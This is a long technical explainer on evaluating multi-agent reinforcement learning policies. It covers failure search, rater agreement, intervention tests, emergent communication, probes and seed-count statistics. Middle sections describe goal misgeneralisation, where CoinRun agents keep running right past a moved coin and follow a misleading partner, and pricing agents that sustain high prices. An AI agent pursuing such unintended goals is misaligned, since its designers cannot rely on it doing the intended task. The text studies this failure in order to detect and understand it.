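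*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, draws a separate diagram for each episode. With nine agents and seven tasks, 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams, so any three diagrams would cover just 3% of the episodes. But the diagrams fell into six groups by their number of connections, which suggests that many of the differences were small.

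The researchers compared summaries based on these diagrams with simpler ones that show each agent's most likely sequence of tasks side by side. The 20 participants answered 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the simpler ones. One likely reason is that combining each agent's most likely behaviour may not give the team's most likely behaviour. Suppose two robots split up in 90% of episodes, with each equally likely to be the one that goes north, and both go north in the other 10%. Each robot goes north 55% of the time, so separate summaries would suggest that they usually go north together.

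A further study with 21 people tested written explanations. Participants had to predict, for example, whether robots would complete a task in a new situation. They did better when the explanation separated conditions that must hold from conditions that may matter than when they read simpler explanations that presented every condition as certain.

### Searching for failures

To find rare failures, researchers can choose the test situations deliberately. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict how likely an agent was to fail from a given starting situation. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned mostly from earlier, weaker versions of the same agents. The researchers then sampled many starting situations, ran the agent only in the one where the predicted chance of failure was highest, and repeated this until the agent failed.

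| Task | Random testing: episodes per failure | Guided search: episodes per failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Standing humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

Across five agents per task, the search found failures a median of 198 times faster in driving and 3,100 times faster with the humanoid.

The humanoid's failure rate in ordinary use is still about 1 in 110,000. The 1 in 33 figure is its failure rate during the search, which concentrates on dangerous starts. Likewise, the Go attacker's 97% win rate doesn't estimate how often KataGo loses to ordinary opponents.

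Researchers can recover the ordinary rate if they know how much the search favoured each start. For this purpose, Uesato and colleagues drew starts at random and ran each with a probability that rose with its predicted danger. They then estimated the failure rate as

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,C_t$$

where *C* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, *p* is the probability of the start *x* in ordinary use, and *q* is its probability in the search.

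For example, suppose 1% of warehouse layouts are narrow, and robots collide in half of the episodes on these layouts but never on the others. The true collision rate is 0.5%. If a search uses narrow layouts half the time, collisions will occur in 25% of its episodes. Each of these episodes is weighted by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and 25% × 0.02 gives the true rate of 0.5%.

With this correction, estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three took 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing. The method also helped to choose among 50 checkpoints from the humanoid's training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those. The guided estimates led to a policy more than three times as reliable.

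The search depends on finished agents failing in roughly the same ways as their weaker predecessors. If training introduces a new kind of failure, the network may rate the starts that lead to it as safe, so that the search rarely tests them. The correction can't account for failures the search never finds.

### When observers disagree

Viewers can disagree about what happened in a set of episodes even if the sample is perfect. One viewer might say that a foraging robot is waiting for its partner, while another thinks it is stuck. A written definition reduces such disagreements. For example, "waiting" could mean standing next to an apple for at least three steps while a partner moves closer. Researchers should use practice clips to settle the definition before anyone rates the real ones.

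Raters should also not know which training method produced a clip, since they may expect more teamwork from the new method. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) describes a blind comparison in which an evaluator who had no part in the training tested two robot policies without knowing which was which. Each policy faced the same ten starting situations twice. Blinding can fail if one method has a recognisable style, so it helps to ask raters afterwards to guess the method.

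Videos can show more than the policy's behavior, so *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) removed the points and remaining lives from its game clips to avoid influencing viewers. What researchers already know can also influence which test situations they choose. *GARDEN* (2026), a paper on designing rewards for cooperative agents, discloses that its researchers had already looked at one of the supposedly unseen test scenarios in pilot experiments.

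Simple percentages make raters look more consistent than they are when a behaviour is rare. Suppose two raters each mark 10 of 100 clips as "waiting" but have only four of those clips in common. They agree on 88 clips, mostly because both left them unmarked. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here the observed agreement *p*ₒ is 0.88. Chance agreement *p*ₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82, so kappa is only 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

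Observers can also agree and be wrong. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026), 200 people judged the goals and relationships of agents in 100 short animations, with 20 people judging each animation. When the raters were split into random halves, the two groups' average judgements correlated at 0.92 for goals and 0.96 for relationships. But the raters correctly identified only 78% of the goals and 89% of the relationships.

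Those correlations compare averages over about ten people, but a research team may have only one or two raters. The Spearman–Brown formula relates the reliability of a group to that of its members. If raters are interchangeable, it gives a correlation between two individuals of about 0.53 for goals and 0.71 for relationships.

The researchers could measure accuracy because the animations had known answers. Nobody has known answers for what a trained policy is "trying" to do, so raters are more reliable when they record what an agent did, such as standing still for three steps, than when they record why.

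## Does a behaviour show what the policy is responding to?

Suppose every recording shows a foraging robot stopping beside a heavy apple until its partner arrives, and every rater agrees that it stopped. The robot's rule could be to wait until the partner is in place, or to stop for three steps and then try to pick up the apple. If the partner always arrives on the third step, the two rules produce identical recordings, so watching more of them won't show which rule the robot follows. Delaying the partner until the fifth step would, because under the second rule the robot would try to pick up the apple before the partner arrived. Intervention tests like this one can show which part of a situation a policy responds to.

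### Two rules that agree during training

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards only reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles.

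This is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. The reward in CoinRun was correct, but it couldn't distinguish between two rules that always led to the same behaviour in training. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much less common.

"Go right" was only a guess about the agent's rule, since the agent might have been heading for the wall behind the coin. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it walked through and kept going right.

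*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode. In training, its partner was an expert that visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. With a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following and was penalised repeatedly, even though its observations included the penalties. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1.

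When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. Shah and colleagues count this as a loss of skill, not goal misgeneralisation. They define goal misgeneralisation as behaviour that fits a different goal even though the agent is still able to do the intended task in the new situation, perhaps after a little extra training. A goal here is a task that the behaviour performs well, and the agent needn't have any inner desire to do it.

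Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to separate misdirected skill from lost skill. It compares how probable a recorded path τ is for an agent that pursues some goal and for a fixed rule without one:

$$\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)\;>\;\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here *R* runs over possible reward functions, *d* runs over possible fixed rules, and η is the weight each receives in advance. If the inequality holds on average but the agent earns little of the intended reward, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. The researchers calculated both sums for a small grid, but this quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments. They also note that systems of several agents don't fit naturally into this scheme.

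### Words that predict more than the clip shows

Words such as "cooperates" and "deceives" are hypotheses about a policy, and a clip of one wait or one false message is not enough to test them. If a robot cooperates by waiting for its partner, it should also wait for a slow partner and give up on one that has left. If an agent deceives another with a false message, the message should change what the other agent does, and the sender should behave differently when no other agent is receiving its messages.

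*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) tests whether two simulated sellers that learn to set prices punish each other for undercutting. Each seller chooses one of 15 prices after observing both sellers' previous prices, and most pairs settle well above the competitive level. In an earlier experiment, researchers forced one seller to cut its price for one period. The rival cut its price too, and then both prices recovered. The researchers interpreted this as a punishment that deters undercutting. This interpretation matters to regulators because sellers that retaliate to keep prices high are behaving like a cartel.

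Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of sellers, froze the policies and found the same pattern in 98% of them. They then forced one seller to raise its price, and the rival cut its own in 960 pairs. The cut could still be punishment, because a punishment rule may react to any departure from the usual price. But in 914 pairs, every possible starting point led back to the same prices or cycle of prices, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance.

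A working threat should also make undercutting unprofitable. The one-period price cut in the original experiment lost money in 92% of pairs. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible departure against each frozen partner, and it raised profits by 17.5% on average. The high prices also depended on the pairing. On a scale from 0 (competitive prices) to 1 (monopoly prices), the sellers averaged 0.669 with their training partners and 0.134 with partners from other training runs.

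Hand-written punishment rules fit into the same kind of policy table, so the format didn't prevent the agents from learning such a rule. The high prices are real, but the tests give little support to the claim that a threat of punishment sustains them.

Other descriptions of recorded behaviour also have rivals that a suitable test can expose:

| Description | Another rule that fits the recording | Test |
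|---|---|---|
| The agents tell each other their plans | The messages match the sender's actions, but nobody uses them | Change a message and observe the receiver |
| The team reacts to the enemy | The team repeats a memorised sequence | Change the starting positions |
| The agent adapts to its partner | The agent relies on the partner's usual behaviour | Bring in a partner that stands still |
| The seller punishes price cuts | Prices recover after any disturbance | Force a price rise |

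### Messages that nobody uses

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) splits communication into two parts. Positive signalling, the only part many researchers had checked, means that an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. Positive listening means that the messages change another agent's behaviour.

Lowe and colleagues had two agents play a game with new, random payoffs every round. Both agents saw the payoffs, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. Some agents seemed to announce their next action clearly. The researchers measured this with speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, which is 0 if the two are unrelated. They then repeated the training with several changes.

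| Training | Two actions | Four actions | Eight actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Receivers get random messages instead | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

When receivers got random messages instead of the sender's, the sender's messages couldn't help anybody, but they still predicted the sender's actions about as well as before. This happened because the network's action and message outputs share an internal layer. As the network learns to choose actions, that layer learns to separate situations that call for different actions, so the messages also differ between those situations, even if the message output is never trained. When separate networks produced the actions and messages, most of the relationship between the two disappeared.

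To test listening, a researcher can keep the situation fixed, change only the message and compare the receiver's action probabilities. Lowe and colleagues call their measure the causal influence of communication. For one situation *o*, it is

$$\sum_{m}p(m)\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid o,m)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid o,m)}{\pi(a\mid o)}$$

where *p* is the probability that the sender chooses message *m*, and the denominator is the receiver's average policy over all messages. Suppose two messages are equally likely, and the receiver goes left with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The influence is then about 0.53 bits. If the receiver goes left half the time after either message, it is 0.

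In the experiment, changing the message had almost no effect in 89% of games with two actions and in 99.9% of games with eight. With four possible messages, the published values start at 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4, rather than at 0 as the formula implies, so the reported average of 1.408 means very little influence.

The agents may have ignored the messages because they were redundant. A separate network that was given the payoffs could predict an opponent's action almost as well without the message as with it.

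The same test can also detect real listening. *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020) reports a causal influence of 1.0 for its receiver and interprets this as extreme sensitivity to messages. The receiver also gave messages more weight as its reward rose above that of an agent without communication. A value of 1.0 would be below the minimum in Lowe and colleagues' results, so comparing the raw numbers requires checking the scales first.

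Muting the channel after training is a poor test. Neural networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs, so a policy that has never received an empty message may break down even if the messages carried no useful information. Lowe and colleagues recommend swapping ordinary messages, or training one set of agents with a channel and another without.

Averaging over rounds can also hide the fact that an agent is using the messages it receives. Suppose the sender always announces its action truthfully and the receiver chooses the best reply. Because the payoffs change every round, the best reply to the same announcement varies. Over many rounds, the messages and replies look unrelated, although the receiver uses every message.

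### Teams that hardly observe the battle

Some teams in *SMACv2* did well in StarCraft battles without observing them. Their only inputs were each soldier's identity number and the time step. Trained soldiers often concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time or lure enemies into a chase, which looks like a reaction to what the enemy does but may not be one.

On several of the older maps, blind MAPPO teams won as often as teams with normal observations. On others, such as one with 27 soldiers against 30, they won less often but still had a high win rate.

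The experiment shows that a win on these maps is weak evidence that a team is reacting to anything. It doesn't prove that ordinary teams ignore the enemy, since the blind teams trained separately. The researchers also hid all the battle information and tried to predict a trained QMIX team's estimates of its future reward. For most of an episode, the error was 5% to 10% of the average estimate. But QMIX may still have been using its observations. If the soldiers are always in roughly the same places at step 20, the time step predicts both what QMIX observes and what it estimates.

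The older maps fixed unit types and starting positions, but the paper's new benchmark randomises them in every episode. Blind teams learned no good policy on any of the new maps, including those where ordinary teams often win. A high win rate on the new benchmark is therefore much better evidence that a team responds to the battle. To find out which information a particular policy uses, a researcher would still have to change that information, for example by moving one enemy, and compare the team's next actions.

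### Unfamiliar partners and kitchens

Average reward can also hide how an agent responds to an unusual partner. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with unit tests, which programmers use to check whether a program gives the right result in a specific case. Its tests for Overcooked use situations in which the right action is obvious to a person.

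Some tests change the state of the kitchen, for instance by leaving a finished soup on a counter. Others change the partner, which may keep trying to deliver a soup while the agent blocks the way. A third group is meant to require memory, including one test where the partner stands still and the agent should notice and take over its work. The researchers varied details such as starting positions, because learned policies can react to differences that should be irrelevant. They ran 50 episodes per test and recorded the share that succeeded.

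None of the trained agents scored above 65% on the tests. Test scores and average reward sometimes ranked training methods differently. Starting training episodes from moments in recorded human games generally raised test scores, but the average reward with a separate set of simulated partners stayed the same or fell. A developer who looked only at the reward would have had no reason to use these varied starts.

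In another comparison, policies trained with two kinds of simulated human earned a higher average reward than policies trained with one, but their test scores were about the same. This is probably because the partners used to measure the reward were a mixture of the same two kinds, so the higher reward may reflect familiarity with those partners.

An agent can pass the memory tests without remembering what its partner did. As a check, the researchers ran their tests on a hand-designed planning program that has almost no memory. It scored 75% on the memory tests, higher than any of the trained agents, which did have memory. To test memory itself, a researcher could give an agent the same kitchen twice with different histories and see whether it acts differently.

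### From a visible pattern to a tested rule

*Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, October 2026) shows how several tests can build on each other. The study placed 640 agents on a ring of 64 patches. The researchers assigned 448 agents to be "cooperators", which produce a resource, and 192 to be "defectors", which only consume it. The agents learn only whether to stay, move left or move right, based on the resource and crowding in their own patch and the two beside it. All agents benefit from the resource and lose from crowding.

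The researchers trained ten populations for each main condition and froze the policies. When only the cooperators learned, they gathered in visible clusters around the richest patches. The researchers measured the clustering by dividing the variance of the number of cooperators per patch by its mean. This ratio is about 1 for random placement and was 24.7 for the trained cooperators.

One explanation is that cooperators move towards richer patches. To test it, Zhang and Zhao counted the cooperators' actions and condensed the policies into a short list of probabilities. On a poor patch with one richer neighbour, for example, cooperators moved towards it 71% of the time and away from it 8% of the time. The researchers then replaced the trained policies with these probabilities, which ignore crowding and differences between agents, and ran them from new starting positions.

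| Rule for the cooperators | Clustering |
|---|---|
| Trained policies | 24.6 |
| Simple rule | 27.3 |
| Simple rule without the preference for richer patches | 0.8–1.2 |
| Simple rule with a fixed one-third chance of staying | 28.0 |

The preference for richer patches was therefore enough to produce clusters, and without it the clusters vanished in all 50 test episodes. Removing cooperators' habit of staying put more often on rich patches, which could also have explained the clusters, made no difference. Zhang and Zhao say that the simple rule is a smaller model and not an equivalent of the trained policies, so strictly they showed only that the preference is necessary in that model.

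They also tested the trained defectors with different partners. The defectors reduced clustering from 11.0 to 7.9 when they joined cooperators they had trained with, but raised it from 24.7 to 45.6 when they joined cooperators that had trained with randomly moving defectors. Anyone who saw only one of these pairings might conclude that defectors break up clusters or that they strengthen them, depending on which one they saw.

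When cooperators learned four times as fast as defectors, the clusters moved around the ring together, and the cooperators preferred the direction in which the clusters moved. Since the researchers measured both the preference and the movement in the same episodes, the match alone couldn't show that the preference caused the movement. They therefore averaged each original policy with its mirror image, which removes any general preference for left or right.

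Mirroring also makes actions more random, and randomness alone might break up a moving group. As a control, the researchers added random actions to the original policies until the average rate of changed actions matched the rate under mirroring. They did this at two pairs of learning rates, here called fast and slow.

| Policies | Fast: episodes with travel | Fast: clustering | Slow: episodes with travel | Slow: clustering |
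|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49 of 50 | 14.8 | 50 of 50 | 22.6 |
| Mirrored | 0 of 50 | 7.3 | 2 of 50 | 20.9 |
| Extra random actions | 4 of 50 | 3.0 | 4 of 50 | 2.5 |

Extra randomness also stopped most of the travel, so the loss of travel doesn't by itself identify the cause. But randomness nearly destroyed the clusters, while mirroring left many of them intact but stationary. This supports a specific role for the shared direction. The control is imperfect because it matches how often actions change but not the situations in which they change.

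The explanation applies to policies from a particular stage of training. With more training, some populations stopped travelling or reversed direction. When only cooperators learned, total welfare was lower than under random movement (1,759 versus 2,199), mainly because the clusters were crowded. Each agent had learned from its own payoff, which didn't include the crowding it imposed on others.

### What internal evidence adds

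Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a policy's network. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a 2026 blog post, describes a test of whether one agent represents where another is going. Two agents on a small grid had to reach separate goals through three corridors without colliding. Neither was told the other's goal.

The experimenter trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the partner's corridor from an agent's internal state. On the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.344 at the start of an episode, about chance, and 0.903 by step five. The internal state therefore contained information about the corridor by step five, but the partner has already moved by then, so the probe's later score may only reflect the partner's position. A second probe that received only that position would show how much the internal state adds.

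The experimenter then inserted the probe's pattern for a given corridor into the agent's network during an episode. The action probabilities shifted slightly at that step, but the agent's longer-term behaviour didn't change. Only the pattern for the right-hand corridor had more effect than a random one. The post suggests that the numbers most useful for predicting the partner's goal may not be the ones the policy uses to choose actions. The messages that Lowe and colleagues studied were also informative but had little effect.

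Attempts to extend the method failed. On puzzle levels designed for one player, one agent solved the puzzle while the other stood in a corner. In Overcooked, the available agents compressed the whole kitchen into 64 numbers. Inserting a pattern associated with dishes lowered the team's score by 20 points, the value of one soup, but the experimenter couldn't tell which dish or which cook the pattern represented. The two agents in the corridor experiment also shared one network, so the apparent knowledge of a partner's goal might be a by-product of sharing. The post proposes training separate networks next time.

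Different parts of one agent can suggest different goals. The CoinRun agent had a second network that estimated future reward, and its estimates were highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. Those estimates alone might suggest that the agent was heading for the wall, but under its policy the agent went straight through the wall.

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for more work on direct interpretability, which means analysing a trained network without redesigning it to be easier to understand. They think such methods could identify agents with similar roles, decode learned messages and track skills as they appear or disappear during training.

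Poupart and colleagues call their proposed uses speculative and acknowledge serious difficulties. Some explanations are illusions, there is usually no known correct explanation to compare them with, and causes are hard to separate. For now, a probe is most useful for suggesting what to change in an intervention test. If altering a supposed representation of a partner's goal doesn't change the agent's behaviour, the claim that the agent relies on it needs more support.

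### The changes nobody thought of

Intervention tests cover only the changes that someone chose to make. Knott and colleagues looked for new cases by watching agents play and by playing with them in unusual ways. But they say that a test suite will never be complete, and that even a perfect score wouldn't prove an agent robust.

Computers can sometimes search more widely. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could calculate the best departure from a pricing pattern because each seller faces only 225 combinations of previous prices. Most tasks are far too large for this. Even a kitchen with just ten features, each either normal or unusual, has 1,024 possible combinations. A researcher who starts from the normal kitchen and changes a single feature in each test will try only ten of the other 1,023.

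## How many training runs does a comparison of scores need?

The intervention tests above examine trained policies. A claim that one training method scores higher than another also covers policies nobody has trained yet, so the number of training runs matters as well as the number of test episodes.

### Two parts of the error

Suppose a researcher trains a method *R* times and tests each resulting checkpoint in *M* episodes, each on a new environment instance. If the runs are independent, the average of all the scores has the variance

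$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{inst}}^2}{R\,M}$$

The run variance, σ²_run, measures how much the checkpoints' scores would differ if each were tested on unlimited episodes. The instance variance, σ²_inst, measures how much one checkpoint's score varies from episode to episode, both because the instances differ and because of luck within each episode. The square root of the total is the standard error, roughly how far the measured average tends to fall from the true one.

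Doubling the number of test episodes per run, *M*, halves only the second part, while doubling the number of training runs, *R*, halves both. With a single training run, the first part therefore stays at its full size however many test episodes are added.

If every run faces the same *M* instances, there is a third part, because an unusually easy set of instances raises all the scores together. More runs don't reduce it. It mostly cancels out when two methods face the same instances, as long as instances that are easy for one are also easy for the other.

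### The Physical Deception results

Sidahmed and Chavdarova tested four versions of MADDPG on Physical Deception. Two good agents try to get close to a target while misleading an adversary, which wins if it ends the episode closer to the target. The researchers treat an adversary win rate of 0.5 as the sign of an equilibrium, so results closer to 0.5 are better. As in Territory Paint Wars, though, an even win rate could also come from two weak sides. Besides lookahead, they tried extragradient, which bases each update on a prediction of how the networks will change.

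| Training | Adversary's win rate | Typical distance of a run from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.45 ± 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Lookahead | 0.53 ± 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Extragradient | 0.56 ± 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Lookahead and extragradient | 0.51 ± 0.14 | 0.14 |

The last column combines each method's average distance from 0.5 with its spread. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, and they must be across seeds, because single episodes end in a win or a loss and would have a standard deviation close to 0.5.

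Each seed's win rate comes from 100 test environments. When the adversary wins about half its episodes, the variance of a single result is 0.25, so chance in the instances gives a win rate over 100 episodes a standard deviation of √(0.25/100), or 0.05. Subtracting the variances for the baseline gives

$$0.16^2-0.05^2=0.0231\approx 0.152^2$$

About 90% of the baseline's observed variance therefore lies between runs. For lookahead, the share is about 80%.

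The experiments used five to ten seeds. With five seeds, the baseline's standard error is 0.16/√5, or 0.072. Unlimited testing of the same five checkpoints would reduce it only to 0.068, but five more training runs would reduce it to 0.051. Treating all 500 test episodes (100 per checkpoint) as independent would give a standard error of 0.022, less than a third of the correct value.

To compare two methods, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend Welch's t-test, which allows the methods to have different spreads. The matching 95% interval for the difference is

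$$(\bar x_1-\bar x_2)\pm t\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{R}+\frac{s_2^2}{R}}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation between runs, and *t* is a multiplier that grows as the number of runs falls. With five runs per method, *t* is about 2.36 and the square root is 0.087. The difference between lookahead and the baseline is therefore 0.08 ± 0.20, so lookahead's true win rate could be anywhere from 0.12 below the baseline's to 0.28 above it.

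Since the target is 0.5, a higher win rate isn't necessarily an improvement. With five runs, the baseline's interval is 0.25 to 0.65 and lookahead's is 0.39 to 0.67. Both include the target, and they still would with ten runs. Sidahmed and Chavdarova conclude that lookahead outperformed the baseline here, but these results are also compatible with no difference.

The average can also hide runs that missed the target. If the adversary always won in half of the runs and never won in the others, the average would be 0.5, although no run was balanced. The combined method has the best average at 0.51, but lookahead's individual runs were typically closer to 0.5. That advantage is uncertain too, because with five runs each, two methods with equal true spreads would show a gap as large as 0.16 against 0.11 about half the time.

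### The size of difference that a few runs can detect

A researcher who plans an experiment can calculate how many runs it needs. Suppose the true difference between two methods is Δ, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting it with a test that gives false alarms 5% of the time. This chance is called the power of the test. The number of runs per method is approximately

$$R=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

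The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With the baseline's and lookahead's standard deviations and a true difference of 0.08,

$$R=\frac{7.84\times(0.16^2+0.11^2)}{0.08^2}\approx 46$$

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that their scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, that each run is tested on its own 100 instances, and that 0.16 and 0.11 are the true standard deviations. The last assumption is the weakest. If the 0.16 comes from five runs, the true value could plausibly be from 0.10 to 0.46, so 46 runs is only a rough guide.

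The table shows what other numbers of runs would achieve under the same assumptions.

| Runs per method | 95% interval for the difference | Smallest true difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 5 | ± 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 10 | ± 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 20 | ± 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 46 | ± 0.06 | 0.08 |

If the true difference is 0.08, an experiment with five runs per method has only about a 13% chance of detecting it, and one with ten has about a 23% chance. With five runs, the measured difference usually has to reach about 0.20 to pass the test, so researchers who did detect an effect would typically overestimate it by a factor of at least 2.5.

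Researchers should choose Δ before the experiment, as the smallest difference that would matter to them. Calculating power afterwards from the observed difference adds little. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that this calculation always gives low power for a small observed effect and high power for a large one.

Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives an example in which scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds. Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes 16 runs per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99. The guide warns that using the standard deviation between test episodes, instead of between seeds, would give a meaningless answer.

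Small samples can also make equally good algorithms appear different. Colas and colleagues compared two algorithms on a simulated running task with five seeds each. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.031, below the usual threshold of 0.05, even though the algorithms' true performance was the same. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs of one algorithm with identical settings, split into two groups of five. The groups' learning curves differed with a p-value of 0.0016. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some splits will produce groups with very different results.

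### Dividing a budget between training and testing

More runs are usually the better investment, but each run also needs enough test episodes. Let a training run cost *c*_run and a test episode cost *c*_inst. A total budget *C* then pays for *C*/(*c*_run + *M c*_inst) runs, and the variance of the average score becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{1}{C}\left(\sigma_{\text{run}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{inst}}^2}{M}\right)\left(c_{\text{run}}+M\,c_{\text{inst}}\right)$$

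Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on *M*. One, σ²_run *c*_inst *M*, grows as *M* increases, and the other, σ²_inst *c*_run/*M*, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

$$M=\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{run}}\,\sigma_{\text{inst}}^2}{c_{\text{inst}}\,\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}}$$

Sidahmed and Chavdarova trained each run for 60,000 episodes. Suppose a test episode takes as much compute as a training episode. With the baseline's variances of 0.25 between episodes and 0.0231 between runs, the best *M* is the square root of 60,000 × 0.25/0.0231, or about 800. The next table compares ways to divide 601,000 episodes between training and testing, the total for ten runs with 100 tests each.

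| Test episodes per run | Runs the budget allows | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 0.069 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.051 |
| 800 | 9.9 | 0.049 |
| 60,000 | 5.0 | 0.068 |

Ten test episodes per run are too few, since 100 take almost no extra computation and reduce the error by a quarter. Any number from 100 to 5,000 gives a standard error of about 0.05, so the exact choice within that range hardly matters. Using half the budget for testing is as bad as testing each run only ten times.

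The best *M* is smaller if testing is expensive, perhaps because people have to play with the agents. It falls to about 33 when a test episode costs a hundredth of a training run. The total budget doesn't appear in the formula, so a researcher who receives more money should spend it on more runs, with the same number of tests each. The formula is meant for estimating a method's average score. Someone who wants to find rare failures in one checkpoint needs many more episodes from that checkpoint.

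### Training both methods with the same seeds

Researchers can sometimes get more from the same number of runs by training both methods with the same seeds and comparing them pair by pair. If ρ is the correlation between the paired scores, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{R}$$

If paired scores in Physical Deception had a correlation of 0.5, each method would need about 25 runs instead of 46. Pairing leaves the variance unchanged if the correlation is zero and makes the comparison less precise if it is negative.

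Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured these correlations in a simulated economy with 100 households and a government that learns to set taxes. One version of the government could also pay everyone a basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations between the two versions' results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039, with a paired 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027 for the change. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

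Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few tax regimes the government settles into, and that adding basic income only adjusts the policy within that regime. The two versions used the same learning algorithm and differed only in that policy option. Two unrelated algorithms may respond to the same seed completely differently, so researchers need to measure the correlation before relying on it.

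Evidence from very few pairs is still weak. Even if one method wins all five pairs, a two-sided test that counts only wins and losses gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625.

### The 2022 survey and its protocol

A survey by Gorsane and colleagues of 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 shows how far practice was from these numbers. The papers most commonly used five seeds, which accounted for 41.7% of the recorded uses in StarCraft and 34.8% in the particle environments, the family of tasks that includes Physical Deception. The papers also often lacked a proper measure of uncertainty.

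Scores also varied between papers for reasons unrelated to seeds. Papers reported very different results for QMIX on the same StarCraft map. Some of the variation came from differences in game version and training length, but discrepancies remained when Gorsane and colleagues compared only papers that matched on both.

More runs can't solve another problem, which is that the result can depend on the choice of maps. In Gorsane and colleagues' reanalysis, QMIX's lead over VDN disappeared when they cut the number of maps from 14 to six. The data contained five runs per method, but even a hundred would only have measured the methods more precisely on those six maps. Gorsane and colleagues therefore want the designers of an environment to specify a fixed set of tasks that everyone uses.

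They also propose a standard protocol for cooperative agents:

1. Train each method ten times on every task. Methods that reuse old experience train for 2 million steps, and methods that learn only from fresh experience train for 20 million.
2. Test the policies in 32 episodes after every 10,000 steps, and report the average return with a 95% confidence interval.
3. Test the best joint policy from training in 320 new episodes.
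4. Rescale the returns on each task so that they range from 0 to 1, then combine the tasks using interquartile means and bootstrap intervals.
5. Publish the settings, the code and the raw results.

The protocol fixes the number of runs regardless of how large a difference the researcher hopes to detect. In Physical Deception, ten runs would narrow the interval only to ± 0.13. Ten runs is a better default than five, but it can't replace a power calculation for the specific task.

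### Bootstrap intervals and interquartile means

The protocol takes its number of runs and its statistical methods from Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They trained five single-agent algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see how much scores could vary in an experiment of the usual size. They found that published median scores had sometimes been far too high or too low, and that one algorithm that had looked worse than another was probably better.

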